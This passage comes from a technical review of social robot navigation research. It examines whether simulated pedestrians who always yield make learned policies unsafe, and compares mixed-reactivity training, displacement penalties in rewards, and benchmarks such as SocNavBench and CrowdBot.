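The cafeteria robot initially had a camera mounted at about 90 centimetres and a laptop on top. Trautman and colleagues found that it was "nearly invisible to cafeteria patrons", especially when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. They gave it a bulkier body, roughly the shape of a human torso, with three camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Customers responded well to the change.

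A crowd that cannot see the robot is probably the closest real counterpart to a simulated crowd that ignores it. Other people's legs hide a low, narrow robot, and the denser the crowd, the closer people must be to see it. The people who most need to make room are then the least likely to know it is there.

Somebody who overlooks a robot may still react at the last moment. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) show a pedestrian who suddenly found a robot in front of him. The robot had already begun to avoid him, but he felt unsafe, quickly moved aside and looked at it in surprise. Simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot or always give way do not reproduce this reaction. If a robot has planned its way around someone walking straight ahead, a late jump can put that person back in its path.

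A milder example comes from Lausanne, where Paez-Granados and colleagues report that most shared-control trips went smoothly without bystanders even noticing the robot. People can evidently walk around a machine without paying attention to what it is, perhaps because Qolo's rider looks like any other person in the crowd. It is unclear whether the same people would have made room for an unaccompanied delivery robot.

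### Which simulated pedestrian comes closest?

The studies support different simulated responses, depending on whether people noticed the robot and whether it reacted to them.

| What people did | Closest simulated response |
|---|---|
| Avoided a robot that held its course | Always yielding, but with wider margins |
| Kept their lead over a robot that did its share | Visible setting, with both sides avoiding |
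| Moved near street robots much as they do near people | Visible setting, with extra clearance |
| Made a planner that expects cooperation safer | Visible setting |
| Overlooked a small robot in a cafeteria | Invisible setting |
| Noticed a robot late and jumped aside | Neither |

The visible setting better describes the typical attentive pedestrian, but the exceptions matter more for collisions. In the earlier estimate for mixed crowds, a policy trained among yielding people collided in about 7% of trips when only one person in ten ignored it. These studies don't give the real proportion of people who ignore a robot, which surely varies between a museum, where visitors may be looking out for the robot, and a railway station at rush hour.

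### Speed, size and earlier conduct

People seem to keep further away from faster robots. In Lausanne, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest person grew by about 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second of robot speed in low and medium densities, and by 0.2 metres in the densest crowds. They attribute this to a greater sense of threat. The pedestrian's own speed made much less difference.

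People's distance from Qolo may partly explain its speed, rather than the reverse. The slowing controller and the shared-control mode reduced its speed near people, so it would have been slow when people were close even if its speed hadn't affected them. In a comparison between sites, people left more space around the faster robots, but those robots also differed in appearance and setting. To isolate the effect of speed, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the robot and the place the same. None of these studies tested whether people give way more often to a faster robot, which is different from keeping a greater distance.

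There is less evidence on size. People noticed the cafeteria robot more once it was bulkier, but Trautman and colleagues changed its height, shape and clothing at the same time. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues summarise a review of 27 experiments on how close people and robots come to each other. The review found that broad categories of appearance had small or inconsistent effects. Size probably matters mainly because it affects whether people see the robot.

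If the gymnasium results aren't due to the instructions, how a robot behaves during an encounter affects whether people give way. How it behaved in earlier encounters might too. Each volunteer met the robot about 30 times, often enough to learn whether it ever gave way, but Vassallo and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers' behaviour changed over the trials. Familiarity has some effect, since in one experiment cited by Wojcikiewicz and colleagues, people who had met a robot before stood closer to it.

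If people learn from experience, those who regularly pass a robot that keeps pushing in could start to keep clear of it or stand their ground, whereas an ORCA pedestrian would not adapt in either way.

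## How can training include people who react differently, or charge the robot for displacing them?

Real crowds contain people who make room and people who don't, so a programmer can put both kinds into the simulation. The programmer can also change the score so that the robot loses points whenever it gets in someone's way or makes them move. A mixed crowd makes it risky for the robot to rely on people giving way, and the penalty discourages this even when it is safe.

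### Mixing people who react with people who don't

If even a small share of people ignore the robot, waiting can become a better choice than pushing ahead. In the earlier example with a 2.5-second wait, if the robot can't tell who will ignore it, waiting is better under DS-RNN's reward when one person in twenty ignores the robot. Under CrowdNav's reward, it takes about one in five.

By watching for a moment, the robot can often tell who will avoid it, because those people begin to turn. A policy trained in a mixed crowd may therefore score best by holding its course, watching, and giving way only to people who keep coming. This is much safer than expecting everyone to yield, but no more polite, because the people who react still do most of the avoiding.

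Shen and colleagues built a crowd of this kind for their H2INT policy. At the start of a trip, each simulated person gets a response probability from a range around the crowd's mean. At every step in which the person could see the robot, the simulator uses that probability to draw a yes or a no. The person switches between noticing and ignoring the robot only after several draws in a row contradict their current state, which prevents rapid switching. When the person notices the robot, their ORCA rule includes it. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the robot in that person's calculation with a dummy too far away to affect their path.

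This smoothing makes people more consistent than their probabilities suggest. If a person changed behavior only after three draws in a row favored the change, someone with a 70% response probability would react to a robot in view about 89% of the time, and someone with a 30% probability about 11% of the time. The simulator's response probabilities therefore don't translate directly into the share of people who make room.

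The policy receives only people's positions relative to the robot, not their states, so it must infer who is making room from how those positions change. The robot's movements don't change the probabilities, although walkers in the gymnasium experiments gave up a lead about three times as often to a robot that held its course.

Training starts with a mean probability of 0.8. Whenever the robot succeeds often enough, the simulator lowers the mean, until it reaches zero. The robot first learns to reach its goal with help, then with less and less of it.

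Other simulators use rules instead of chance to vary how pedestrians react. In Malmir and colleagues' simulator, social force pedestrians respond to the robot only if it is within 2 metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them, but they respond to each other from any direction. At the speeds in the head-on example, a distance of 2 metres between centres leaves 0.7 seconds before contact, so the robot can't rely on people avoiding it early. The pedestrians also stop at random for one to three seconds.

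Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023), in *HuNavSim*, offer a choice of six reactions for each simulated person:

| Reaction | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Regular | Treats the robot like another pedestrian |
| Impassive | Treats the robot like an obstacle |
| Surprised | Stops and looks at the robot |
| Curious | Approaches slowly, then loses interest after about 30 seconds |
| Scared | Keeps far away and walks more slowly |
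| Threatening | Walks in front of the robot to block it for about 40 seconds |

None of these people ignores the robot completely. Even the impassive one walks around it as if it were a pillar. CrowdNav has no equivalent of the threatening person. In a test with three existing planners, the robot and this person came within 0.15 to 0.21 metres of each other, compared with about a metre for the regular person. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues trained no policy in their simulator, so the test doesn't show whether training with such people helps.

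Giving simulated pedestrians different avoidance rules is harder than varying how they react to the robot. *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* notes that if some pedestrians follow ORCA and others the social force model, they collide with one another, so the crowd is unsuitable for tests.

### Results from mixed crowds

Shen and colleagues tested H2INT and several other planners among 20 people, with 500 trips per setting. The table gives success rates by mean response probability.

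| Planner | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 97% | 91% | 78% | 69% |
| DS-RNN | 91% | 81% | 72% | 81% |
| CrowdNav++ | 92% | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| H2INT | 99% | 97% | 94% | 95% |

H2INT did best in every column, and its results worsened only slightly as fewer people reacted. Two entries in the last column, where nobody reacts, look unreliable. DS-RNN's result there matches its result at 0.5 in all six published measures, which suggests a copying error. CrowdNav++'s success rate, travel time and path length there are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2022, so they probably come from that paper, which used a slightly different setup. That would explain why CrowdNav++ appears to do better when nobody reacts than when some people do.

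The results also don't show how much the mixed crowd contributes to H2INT's performance. Shen and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time, but they didn't train the same network in crowds where everyone reacts to the robot or everyone ignores it. The robot's score rose faster and more steadily with the gradual reduction than with a fixed difficulty, but that comparison concerns training speed.

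*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) more directly compares its own method, RCRA, which estimates how reactive people are and adjusts the robot's behaviour accordingly, with a policy that makes no explicit estimate. The policy without an estimate was trained across all five of the paper's test scenarios, which differ in how people react. Among people who ignore the robot, it succeeded in 91.92% of trips and RCRA in 95.52%, so the estimate cut failures by almost half. Among people who react, the two succeeded about equally often, but the policy without an estimate travelled 13.92 metres on average and RCRA 11.01. Training without an estimate seems to produce a compromise, a policy that is not cautious enough around people who ignore the robot and takes needless detours around people who react.

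### From a half share to an adjustable share

A planner can also explicitly estimate how much each person cooperates. ORCA assumes that each agent does half of the avoiding, and *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) replaces that fixed half with a variable. AVOCADO is a hand-written rule that needs no training, but a learned policy has to infer the same variable in a mixed crowd.

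Let α be the share of the avoiding that the other person does, from 0 for someone who ignores the robot to 1 for someone who does everything. The robot has to supply the rest, so its condition becomes

(c − (v + (1 − α)·u)) · n ≥ 0

where v is the robot's preferred velocity, c its new velocity, u the smallest change that avoids the collision and n the direction out of the cone. With α = 0.5, this is ORCA. In the head-on example, where u was 0.30 metres per second, the robot changes its velocity by 0.30 if it expects no help, by 0.15 if it expects half, and by 0.03 if it expects 90%.

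The robot's and the person's shares of the correction must add up to at least one, so the robot is safe only if its estimate of the person's share, α, is no higher than the true value. If it estimates 90% for someone who does nothing, 90% of the conflict remains after the robot's first correction.

#### Reading cooperation from movement

AVOCADO estimates the share from the change in the person's velocity between two observations. If Δw is that change, the part of it that lies along u, as a fraction of the whole correction, is

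|Δw · u| / |u|²

A person who shifts sideways by 0.10 metres per second when the correction is 0.30 gets a reading of one third, and someone who keeps walking straight gets zero.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it uses the absolute value, so a person who turns into the robot's path by 0.10 also gets a reading of one third. Second, it compares observations only 0.05 seconds apart. An ORCA pedestrian changes velocity at once, but Helbing and Molnár assumed that real people take about half a second to adjust. In 0.05 seconds they would complete roughly a tenth of the change, so someone doing half of the avoiding would at first get a reading of about 5%. This underestimate is on the safe side because it makes the robot do more of the avoiding.

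A single reading is noisy, so the planner keeps a running estimate o, which is α rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It changes over time according to

do/dt = f · (A · tanh(a·o + g·e) − o) + b

Here e is the latest reading on a similar scale, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constants a and g weigh the old estimate against the new reading, f sets how fast old evidence fades, and b expresses an initial leaning. The attention, A, is near zero when there is no risk of collision and rises as the time to collision shrinks. When the robot is far from anyone, the estimate rests at its starting value, b/f. Once attention passes a threshold, that resting point becomes unstable and the estimate moves towards one of two values, which represent cooperative and uncooperative. The robot therefore commits to a judgement while it still has time to act.

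The robot's starting estimate of how much others will cooperate affects whether it collides. In simulated head-on meetings, a robot that started with a high estimate hit an agent that ignored it, because it couldn't correct the estimate in time. When the estimate started near zero, the robot collided with another AVOCADO robot, probably because both did too much of the avoiding. Starting at one half avoided both collisions.

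#### Tests in mixed groups

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 25 agents, of which 1% to 100% were robots running the planner under test and the rest ignored the robots. AVOCADO had the highest success rates overall. RVO-RL, a learned policy designed for reciprocal avoidance, did best when everyone cooperated and got worse as uncooperative agents joined. This is further evidence that a learned policy can depend on reciprocity, although the cooperative agents here were other robots. The uncooperative agents were also slower than the robots (0.75 against 1 metre per second), so a robot could outrun them.

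In 33 runs with real robots, up to three pedestrians at a time crossed a 6-by-6-metre arena without instructions on how to treat the robots. When one pedestrian stepped out of the way, the robot drove straight on, and when others didn't cooperate at all, the robots did all the avoiding. A robot with a clear path would drive straight on whatever its estimate of the person, so doing so isn't clear evidence that the estimate worked. The robots got everyone's position from a camera system around the arena, which is more precise than the sensors a delivery robot would carry.

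Estimating how cooperative each person is makes a robot safer among people who ignore it, but it can also make the robot less considerate, because it leaves more of the avoiding to people it has classified as cooperative. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues intend this effect and call the robot's behaviour in that case "more selfish".

### Charging the robot for entering someone's path

Changing the reward can make such behaviour unprofitable. The 2022 version of CrowdNav++ by Liu and colleagues charges the robot for being where someone is about to be, as mentioned earlier. If its current position overlaps a forecast k steps ahead, for k up to five, the penalty for that person is

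−20 / 2^k

or −10 for one step ahead and −0.625 for five. If several forecasts overlap, only the worst one counts, for each person and then across the whole crowd. If the robot is in the way of one person two and three steps ahead and of another four steps ahead, it loses 5 points for that step.

The charge applies again at every step, so it adds up. Suppose a robot and a person cross paths at right angles, both with a radius of 0.3 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second. The robot crosses the person's line when the person is 1.25 metres away from the crossing point. They pass each other with a gap of 28 centimetres, so DS-RNN's closeness penalty, which starts at 25 centimetres, would be zero. With quarter-second steps and a straight-line forecast, CrowdNav++ charges as follows:

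| Position of the robot | Nearest forecast it overlaps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm before the person's line | 4 steps ahead | −1.25 |
| On the line | 3 steps ahead | −2.5 |
| 25 cm past it | 2 steps ahead | −5 |
| 50 cm past it | 2 steps ahead | −5 |
| Total | | −13.75 |

The penalty for cutting in front of this person is larger than the 10-point reward for reaching the goal. The robot gets no penalty for passing behind them, even a centimetre from their back, because all their forecast positions are ahead of them and the reward has no separate penalty for closeness.

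The straight-line version of CrowdNav++ succeeded more often than the same network without forecasts or the penalty (87% against 67%) and spent less of its time in someone's upcoming path (7.0% against 16.1%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the straight-line version also received the forecasts as input.

#### When the forecast already includes the yielding

Pedestrians in CrowdNav++ don't react to the robot, so a forecast of where they will go also shows where they wanted to go. In a crowd that reacts, the two can differ. Suppose the person in the example sees the robot coming and stops 70 centimetres short of its path. A straight-line forecast now keeps them in that spot, so the robot can drive past without a penalty even though it made them stop. If the person reacts more than five steps (1.25 seconds) ahead, the robot is never penalised.

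A prediction model trained on people who always yield could forecast a person's sidestep before it begins. To penalize the robot for causing that sidestep, the reward needs an estimate of where the person would have gone if the robot hadn't been there.

### Charging for the displacement itself

A simulator can measure how much the robot displaces a person by calculating the same step twice. Agrawal and colleagues use a social force model in which the robot exerts a separate force on pedestrians. At each step, they calculate where the person would be with and without that force. They multiply the distance between the two positions by a constant and subtract the result from the robot's reward, so the robot is penalized for making people stop, slow down or step aside.

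The model's predictions for recorded people near the robot were off by 0.75 metres on average when it treated the robot as another pedestrian, and by 0.59 metres when it used a separate force for the robot.

To test the penalty, Agrawal and colleagues trained a second policy without it and compared the two in five scenarios, with 100 runs each. They used the Fréchet distance to measure how much the robot changed people's paths. This distance is roughly the largest gap between two paths when they are matched as closely as possible.

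| Scenario | With the charge | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along with two-way foot traffic | 0.69 m | 0.78 m |
| Entering a crossing of two streams | 1.25 m | 1.32 m |
| Cutting across two-way traffic | 0.68 m | 0.72 m |
| Starting inside a closing circle of people | 4.72 m | 4.43 m |
| Passing through a standing crowd | 0.70 m | 0.79 m |

The charge reduced the deviation by 5% to 12% in four scenarios, but the reductions were statistically significant only in the first and last. In the closing circle, the policy with the charge did worse. Perhaps no route out of that circle avoids displacing people. Agrawal and colleagues also say they didn't train the robot for that scenario.

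The Fréchet distance compares the shapes of paths and ignores time, so a person who stops for ten seconds and then walks on along the same line has a deviation of zero. The policy with the displacement penalty bent people's paths least, but in four of the five scenarios people reached their goals sooner when the robot used the Dynamic Window Approach, a standard planner without any social rules. In the two-way traffic, they took 14.5 seconds with that planner and 18.7 with the policy.

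Agrawal and colleagues train their robot in a crowd where every simulated pedestrian responds to the robot's force, so it never practises with people who ignore it. They report no collision rates, but their policy kept an average closest distance of at least 1.4 metres.

### Paying to ask for room

In *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020), the robot chooses a direction at every step and can also beep to get people to move. In the simulation, a beep makes people within 1 metre walk directly away from the robot.

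If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and the robot beeps while someone is within 1 metre, it receives

0.2 · (d − 1)

so a beep half a metre from someone costs 0.10 points and a beep right next to someone almost 0.20. If the robot doesn't beep but comes within 0.2 metres, it receives 0.5 · (d − 0.2). Nishimura and Yonetani chose the larger factor so that crowding people would cost more than beeping at them. With these distances it doesn't, because crowding someone costs at most 0.10 per step, while a beep at the same distance costs at least 0.16.

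Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point and the discount is the same as CrowdNav's, so a 2.5-second wait still reduces the reward by about 0.23. One or two beeps at half a metre therefore reduce it by less than waiting does.

Nishimura and Yonetani compared this robot with SARL, the same kind of network without the beep, over 500 trips at each crowd size.

| People | Success, with / without beep | Collision, with / without beep | Timeout, with / without beep |
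|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8% / 96.6% | 2.0% / 3.2% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% / 92.2% | 8.6% / 4.6% | 0.4% / 3.2% |
| 15 | 88.0% / 77.8% | 11.8% / 6.4% | 0.2% / 15.8% |
| 20 | 90.6% / 70.0% | 9.4% / 18.4% | 0.0% / 11.6% |

The beep almost eliminated timeouts, the closest measure of robot freezing in these results. But the collision rate nearly doubled with 10 and 15 people, and it fell only in the smallest and largest crowds.

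They also varied the factor of 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.4. A lower penalty for beeping led to more successful trips with 15 people but fewer with 20, probably because people had nowhere to move. In one example, the robot beeped often and ended up in a collision.

L2B penalizes the robot for beeping regardless of the effect, so a beep that moves five people gets the same penalty as one that moves a single person at the same distance. Everyone in range also obeys every beep, so the simulation still has pedestrians who always give way. A beep might alert a real person who hasn't noticed the robot, but some people would ignore it. Nishimura and Yonetani tested L2B only in simulation.

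### Knowing people and setting a price

The earlier break-even calculation can show both corrections at once. Let q again be the probability that a person steps aside, G the reward for the goal, C the collision penalty and D the fraction of the goal reward left after waiting. If the robot also pays x whenever someone steps aside for it, pushing is the better choice only if

q > (D·G + C) / (G + C − x)

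Training with a mixed crowd makes pedestrians less likely to yield, and penalizing the robot for displacing people raises the probability of yielding needed to make pushing worthwhile. Under DS-RNN's reward, that probability must exceed 0.968 without a penalty and 0.984 with a penalty of 0.5 points. With a penalty of 0.96 points or more, pushing gives no advantage even if everyone yields.

Setting q realistically requires knowing how many real people notice a robot, how late they react and whether the robot's behaviour changes their response. An error in q matters less for safety if the collision penalty is large, because even a few simulated people who don't react are then enough to make pushing lower the robot's expected reward. It matters more for efficiency, because a robot trained with too many people who ignore it makes needless detours.

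No measurement can settle x, because it depends on how much inconvenience to pedestrians is acceptable. One possible rule is that a person's time counts as much as the robot's. If someone steps half a metre aside and back over a 4-metre stretch, their path gets 12 centimetres longer, which adds about 0.12 seconds at walking speed. The robot would lose 2.5 seconds by waiting, so under this rule it should push through. To make the robot wait, the reward would have to weight the person's time about 20 times as heavily as the robot's, or include a penalty for surprise and annoyance as well as delay. If the person has to stop for 2.5 seconds, the delays are equal and the rule favours neither side.

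A penalty for displacing people also depends on how the simulated people move, because it can only count the sidesteps that the pedestrian model produces. People who ignore the robot never step aside, so the robot loses points only if it collides with them. A robot trained with the penalty therefore still has to meet such people in training to learn to avoid them.

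## How can a test show that a policy depends on people giving way?

A developer who trains with a mixed crowd or a penalty for displacing people needs a test that varies how people respond to the robot and records what they do. A success rate can't show whether the policy depends on people giving way. If the robot drives straight through a group and five people jump aside, the trip counts as a success, just like a trip in which the robot waits for them to pass.

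Tests with real robots can mislead developers in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) includes reports of robots that had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way, which would partly explain the good record.

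### Who gave way?

Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person who start 20 metres apart and have to swap places. Each either avoids the other early, using a social force model with very cooperative settings, or keeps a constant velocity. The table omits the case in which neither avoids the other and they pass through each other.

| Measure | Only the person avoids | Only the robot avoids | Both avoid |
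|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average speed (m/s) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot's highest acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Clearance (m) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 3.63 | 3.63 | 4.79 |
| Responsibility (robot / person) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The robot that doesn't give way has the fastest and smoothest trip. Clearance and time to collision are the same whether the robot or the pedestrian gives way, because they describe the pair. At the usual thresholds, the robot's behaviour would not count as critical on either measure.

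Responsibility, the measure that Wenzel and Probst propose, does separate the cases. It starts from how close the two would pass if both kept their current velocities:

closest approach = |r × v| / |v|

conflict = max(0, 1 − closest approach / (s₁ + s₂))

Here r is the vector from one party's centre to the other's, v is their relative velocity, and s₁ and s₂ are their radii. The conflict is 1 if they are heading for a dead-centre collision and 0 if they would just miss. At each step, the method calculates how much one party's change in velocity reduced the conflict, compared with keeping its previous velocity. That party's responsibility is the sum of these reductions divided by the initial conflict.

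In the earlier head-on example, where only the pedestrian tries to avoid a collision, the conflict starts at 1. The first correction would make the two pass 0.30 metres apart instead of the required 0.60, so the conflict drops to 0.5. After four corrections, with positions held fixed, the pedestrian's responsibility is about 0.94 and the robot's is 0.

A low score doesn't prove that a robot depends on people giving way. It might hold its course only because it can see the other person turning, and avoid anyone who doesn't. Wenzel and Probst tested only agents with fixed behaviour, but a trained policy could take the robot's place. Its responsibility against each kind of person would then distinguish four kinds of robot:

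| Person who avoids | Person who keeps going | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0, with a collision | Depends on people giving way |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Leaves the avoiding to others when it can |
| About 0.5 | Near 1 | Shares the avoiding |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Never counts on help |

The measure is harder to interpret in a crowd. Wenzel and Probst suggest averaging it over all pairs, but a pedestrian who swerves to avoid a neighbour may also happen to reduce the conflict with the robot, and the measure would count this as making room for the robot.

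### Recorded people who never react

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests a simulated robot among pedestrians who cannot give way to it, because their movements are replayed from recordings of real people in two widely used collections, ETH and UCY. The benchmark has 33 episodes of up to 60 seconds each, with 24 to 72 pedestrians per episode and an average of 44. Biswas and colleagues chose the episodes by hand to include people walking in groups, following one another, pacing and waiting, and left out scenes with very few people.

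Pedestrians keep to their recorded paths and speeds, even when the robot runs into them. The benchmark registers each collision, and an episode with a collision can't count as a success even if the robot reaches its goal.

The benchmark also measures near misses. At each point of the robot's path, it records the distance to the closest pedestrian and the shortest time to collision, assuming that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Biswas and colleagues recommend reading the two together. A robot that follows close behind a crowd has a short distance but a long time to collision, because the robot and the crowd are moving the same way, so it probably disturbs people little. The benchmark caps distances at 10 metres and times at 10 seconds so that faraway people don't inflate the averages.

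Time to collision doesn't show who caused the danger. A robot that stands still while somebody walks towards it has a short time to collision, just like one that cuts in front of somebody. Gaydashenko and colleagues tried to solve this problem by counting collisions with a stationary robot separately.

#### Should people ever have to move?

Biswas and colleagues assume that people recorded without a robot present were walking their preferred paths. A robot should not make them leave those paths, so colliding with a recorded person is a failure. Coming very close is also bad, because a real person would probably have moved aside.

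But people adjust for one another all the time, so the recorded pedestrians' paths already include swerves and pauses made for others. A robot that must never cause such an adjustment has to meet a stricter standard than those pedestrians did.

Biswas and colleagues accept the objection for narrow spaces. Someone walking down the middle of a supermarket aisle or hospital hallway can reasonably be expected to move aside when another person approaches. A robot that prompts the same response is negotiating for space, and the benchmark would wrongly penalize it. They defend their assumption for large, busy places where people form streams, because a robot that tries and fails to cut through a stream disrupts many people. They also defend it where people have priority over the robot, as when a hospital robot carrying laundry meets care staff, patients being moved or wheelchair users.

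There was also a practical reason to use recorded pedestrians who don't react to the robot. Any model of how people react includes assumptions about their speed and how close is acceptable. A planned extension would let recorded people switch to a motion model when a collision was imminent, so that the benchmark could measure how many people changed their route and by how much. Until then, it estimates disruption from the robot's position and speed relative to people who never move for it.

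#### Three planners and a baseline

Biswas and colleagues tested a social force planner, ORCA, the learned policy SA-CADRL and a baseline that avoided buildings but ignored people. They let episodes continue after a collision so that they could compare complete trips. The last two columns cover the 29 episodes that all four planners completed.

| Planner | Success (of 33) | Episodes with a pedestrian collision | Path length (m) | Time to goal (s) |
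|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 32 | 0 | 17.25 | 15.93 |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 17.66 | 22.06 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.70 | 15.14 |
| Baseline | 9 | 23 | 15.88 | 16.08 |

Each planner reached its goal in 32 of the 33 episodes, and they differed only in their collisions. If every pedestrian had moved aside in time, the baseline would have matched the best planner's 97% success rate, even though it ignores people.

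The social force planner kept furthest from people and had the longest times to collision. SA-CADRL came closest, with ORCA in between. The social force planner kept its distance by taking wide curves at almost full speed, so it took less than a second longer than SA-CADRL on average. The exact number of collisions is uncertain because the paper's table lists 1 for the social force planner and 64 for the baseline, while its text gives none and 60.

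ORCA's collisions have a different cause here than in CrowdNav's tests. Because the recorded people don't react, Biswas and colleagues set ORCA to do all the avoiding instead of relying on people to do half. It still collided in eight episodes, which they attribute to its tendency to react late.

SA-CADRL may have relied on cooperation. Its designers treated navigation as cooperative collision avoidance and tested the policy in groups of two or four agents that all followed it. In SocNavBench, it stopped and turned away from people but didn't make room if they kept coming, as one would expect from a policy that relies on others to avoid collisions too. But Biswas and colleagues suggest that it often met situations unlike those in its training, and it received the positions of only the three nearest people. A test in which nobody reacts can't separate these explanations. Separating them would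 take a second run of the same episodes with people who do react.

### A crowd that can react or not

*Crowd against the machine* (Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues, 2021) presents CrowdBot, a simulator whose pedestrians can be set to react to the robot or ignore it. They follow either the social force model or RVO, the forerunner of ORCA. RVO pedestrians can also be set to look ahead 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, so that they react late or early.

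The robot has to travel 40 metres along a corridor 50 metres long and 10 metres wide. The corridor holds 50, 100, 200 or 350 people (0.1 to 0.7 per square metre). They walk in the same direction as the robot, in the opposite direction or across its path, in one stream or two opposing ones. The benchmark has 100 scenarios.

Three of its seven measures compare the robot's travel time, path length and changes of speed with a trip through an empty corridor. Two concern distance to people and time spent in collision. The other two look at the people within 1 metre of the robot:

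speed effect = neighbours' speed / whole crowd's speed

turning effect = whole crowd's turning rate / neighbours' turning rate

Both are low if the robot makes its neighbours walk more slowly or turn more than everyone else. The comparison uses a single run, so there is no need to simulate the same crowd without the robot. But the 1-metre limit probably misses people who make way early. Someone who starts to steer around the robot from 4 metres away may never come within a metre of it.

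Grzeskowiak and colleagues compared a robot that drove straight ahead and ignored people, one that treated them as stationary obstacles, and one that used RVO. At the lowest density, all three scored at or near the maximum for collision-free travel. The researchers conclude that a sparse crowd can avoid a robot that does nothing to avoid people. The two neighbour measures also showed little disturbance, except that people turned more around the robot that treated them as stationary.

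In denser crowds, the robot that ignored people collided more than the other two. Across all the simulations, it had 0.62 collisions per second, compared with 0.61 for the robot that treated people as stationary and 0.31 for the one using RVO. To show that a policy depends on people giving way, a test therefore has to include dense crowds or people who don't react.

The simulator could run such a test with both reactive and non-reactive crowds, but the published results don't report the two separately or include a learned policy.

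### What the guidelines ask for

The guidelines by Francis and colleagues, which grew out of a 2022 symposium, cover both recorded pedestrians and simulated ones that react to the robot. Recorded people can't respond to the robot, and no model of reacting people is perfect. Francis and colleagues therefore recommend that simulators offer recordings, standard models and custom behaviour, and represent a range of behaviours. This recommendation doesn't require developers to test each policy among both kinds of pedestrian.

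They also want benchmarks to measure social behaviour as well as success, and to include a worst-case baseline, such as a planner that drives straight and stops at obstacles. None of their recommended measures shows how far a robot displaces people. The closest is Aggregated Time, the time a chosen group of cooperative agents takes to reach their goals. It would reflect someone stopping for ten seconds, unlike the path-shape measure that Agrawal and colleagues used.

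Simulators can also leave out people who overlook the robot, whom a test most needs to include. Mavrogiannis and colleagues cite the criticism that crowd simulators make every agent follow the same law and know the state of all its neighbours.

Simulations have limits even with better crowds. Francis and colleagues regard ratings by the people who encounter the robot as the best evidence of its social behaviour, and simulation as a cheaper way to filter out bad policies first. For trials with real robots, they suggest at least 30 samples as a rule of thumb, but 30 trips are too few to measure collisions. A policy that collides in 7% of trips, the earlier estimate for a crowd in which one person in ten ignores the robot, would have no collisions in 30 trips about 11% of the time.

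### A short test procedure

Researchers can run the same trained policy among people who all react to the robot, among people who all ignore it, and among mixtures of the two. The crowds should have the same density, starting points and goals. With 500 trips per crowd, a 1% collision rate would mean about 5 collisions and a 7% rate about 35, so the difference would be clear. Training several networks with different random seeds would guard against one unlucky training run.

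The test should also run a second policy, trained among people who ignore the robot, in the same crowds. Every planner tends to collide more when people stop giving way, so a higher collision rate alone does not show that a policy learned to rely on this. The evidence is how much more the rate rises for the policy under test than for the second policy, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

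A second test measures how much the robot delays and diverts people. It simulates each crowd with and without the robot, using the same random numbers, and compares each person's travel time and path. The totals include knock-on effects, since one person's sidestep can make others move too. The full distribution matters as well as the average, because the average is the same whether the robot delays one person by 20 seconds or 20 people by one second each.

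This comparison gives zero for people who ignore the robot. A better measure for that crowd is how long the robot spends in someone's upcoming path, used by Liu and colleagues in 2022.

Third, testers can count how often the robot leaves the area where people walk, then repeat the trips with walls, as in the tests by Li and Garcke. Corridors like the one in CrowdBot prevent such detours from the start.

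Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure, but no study described here combines them for one policy, so the last column is a proposal based on the studies' results.

| Step | Already done | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| All or none react | Yao and colleagues, for one method | Repeat with other learned policies |
| Some react | Shi and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Test a policy trained among people who always yield |
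| Displacement | Agrawal and colleagues, in a crowd where everyone reacts | Compare the same policy across all three kinds of crowd |
| Boundary | Li and Garcke, in a crowd that ignores the robot | Repeat in crowds that react |
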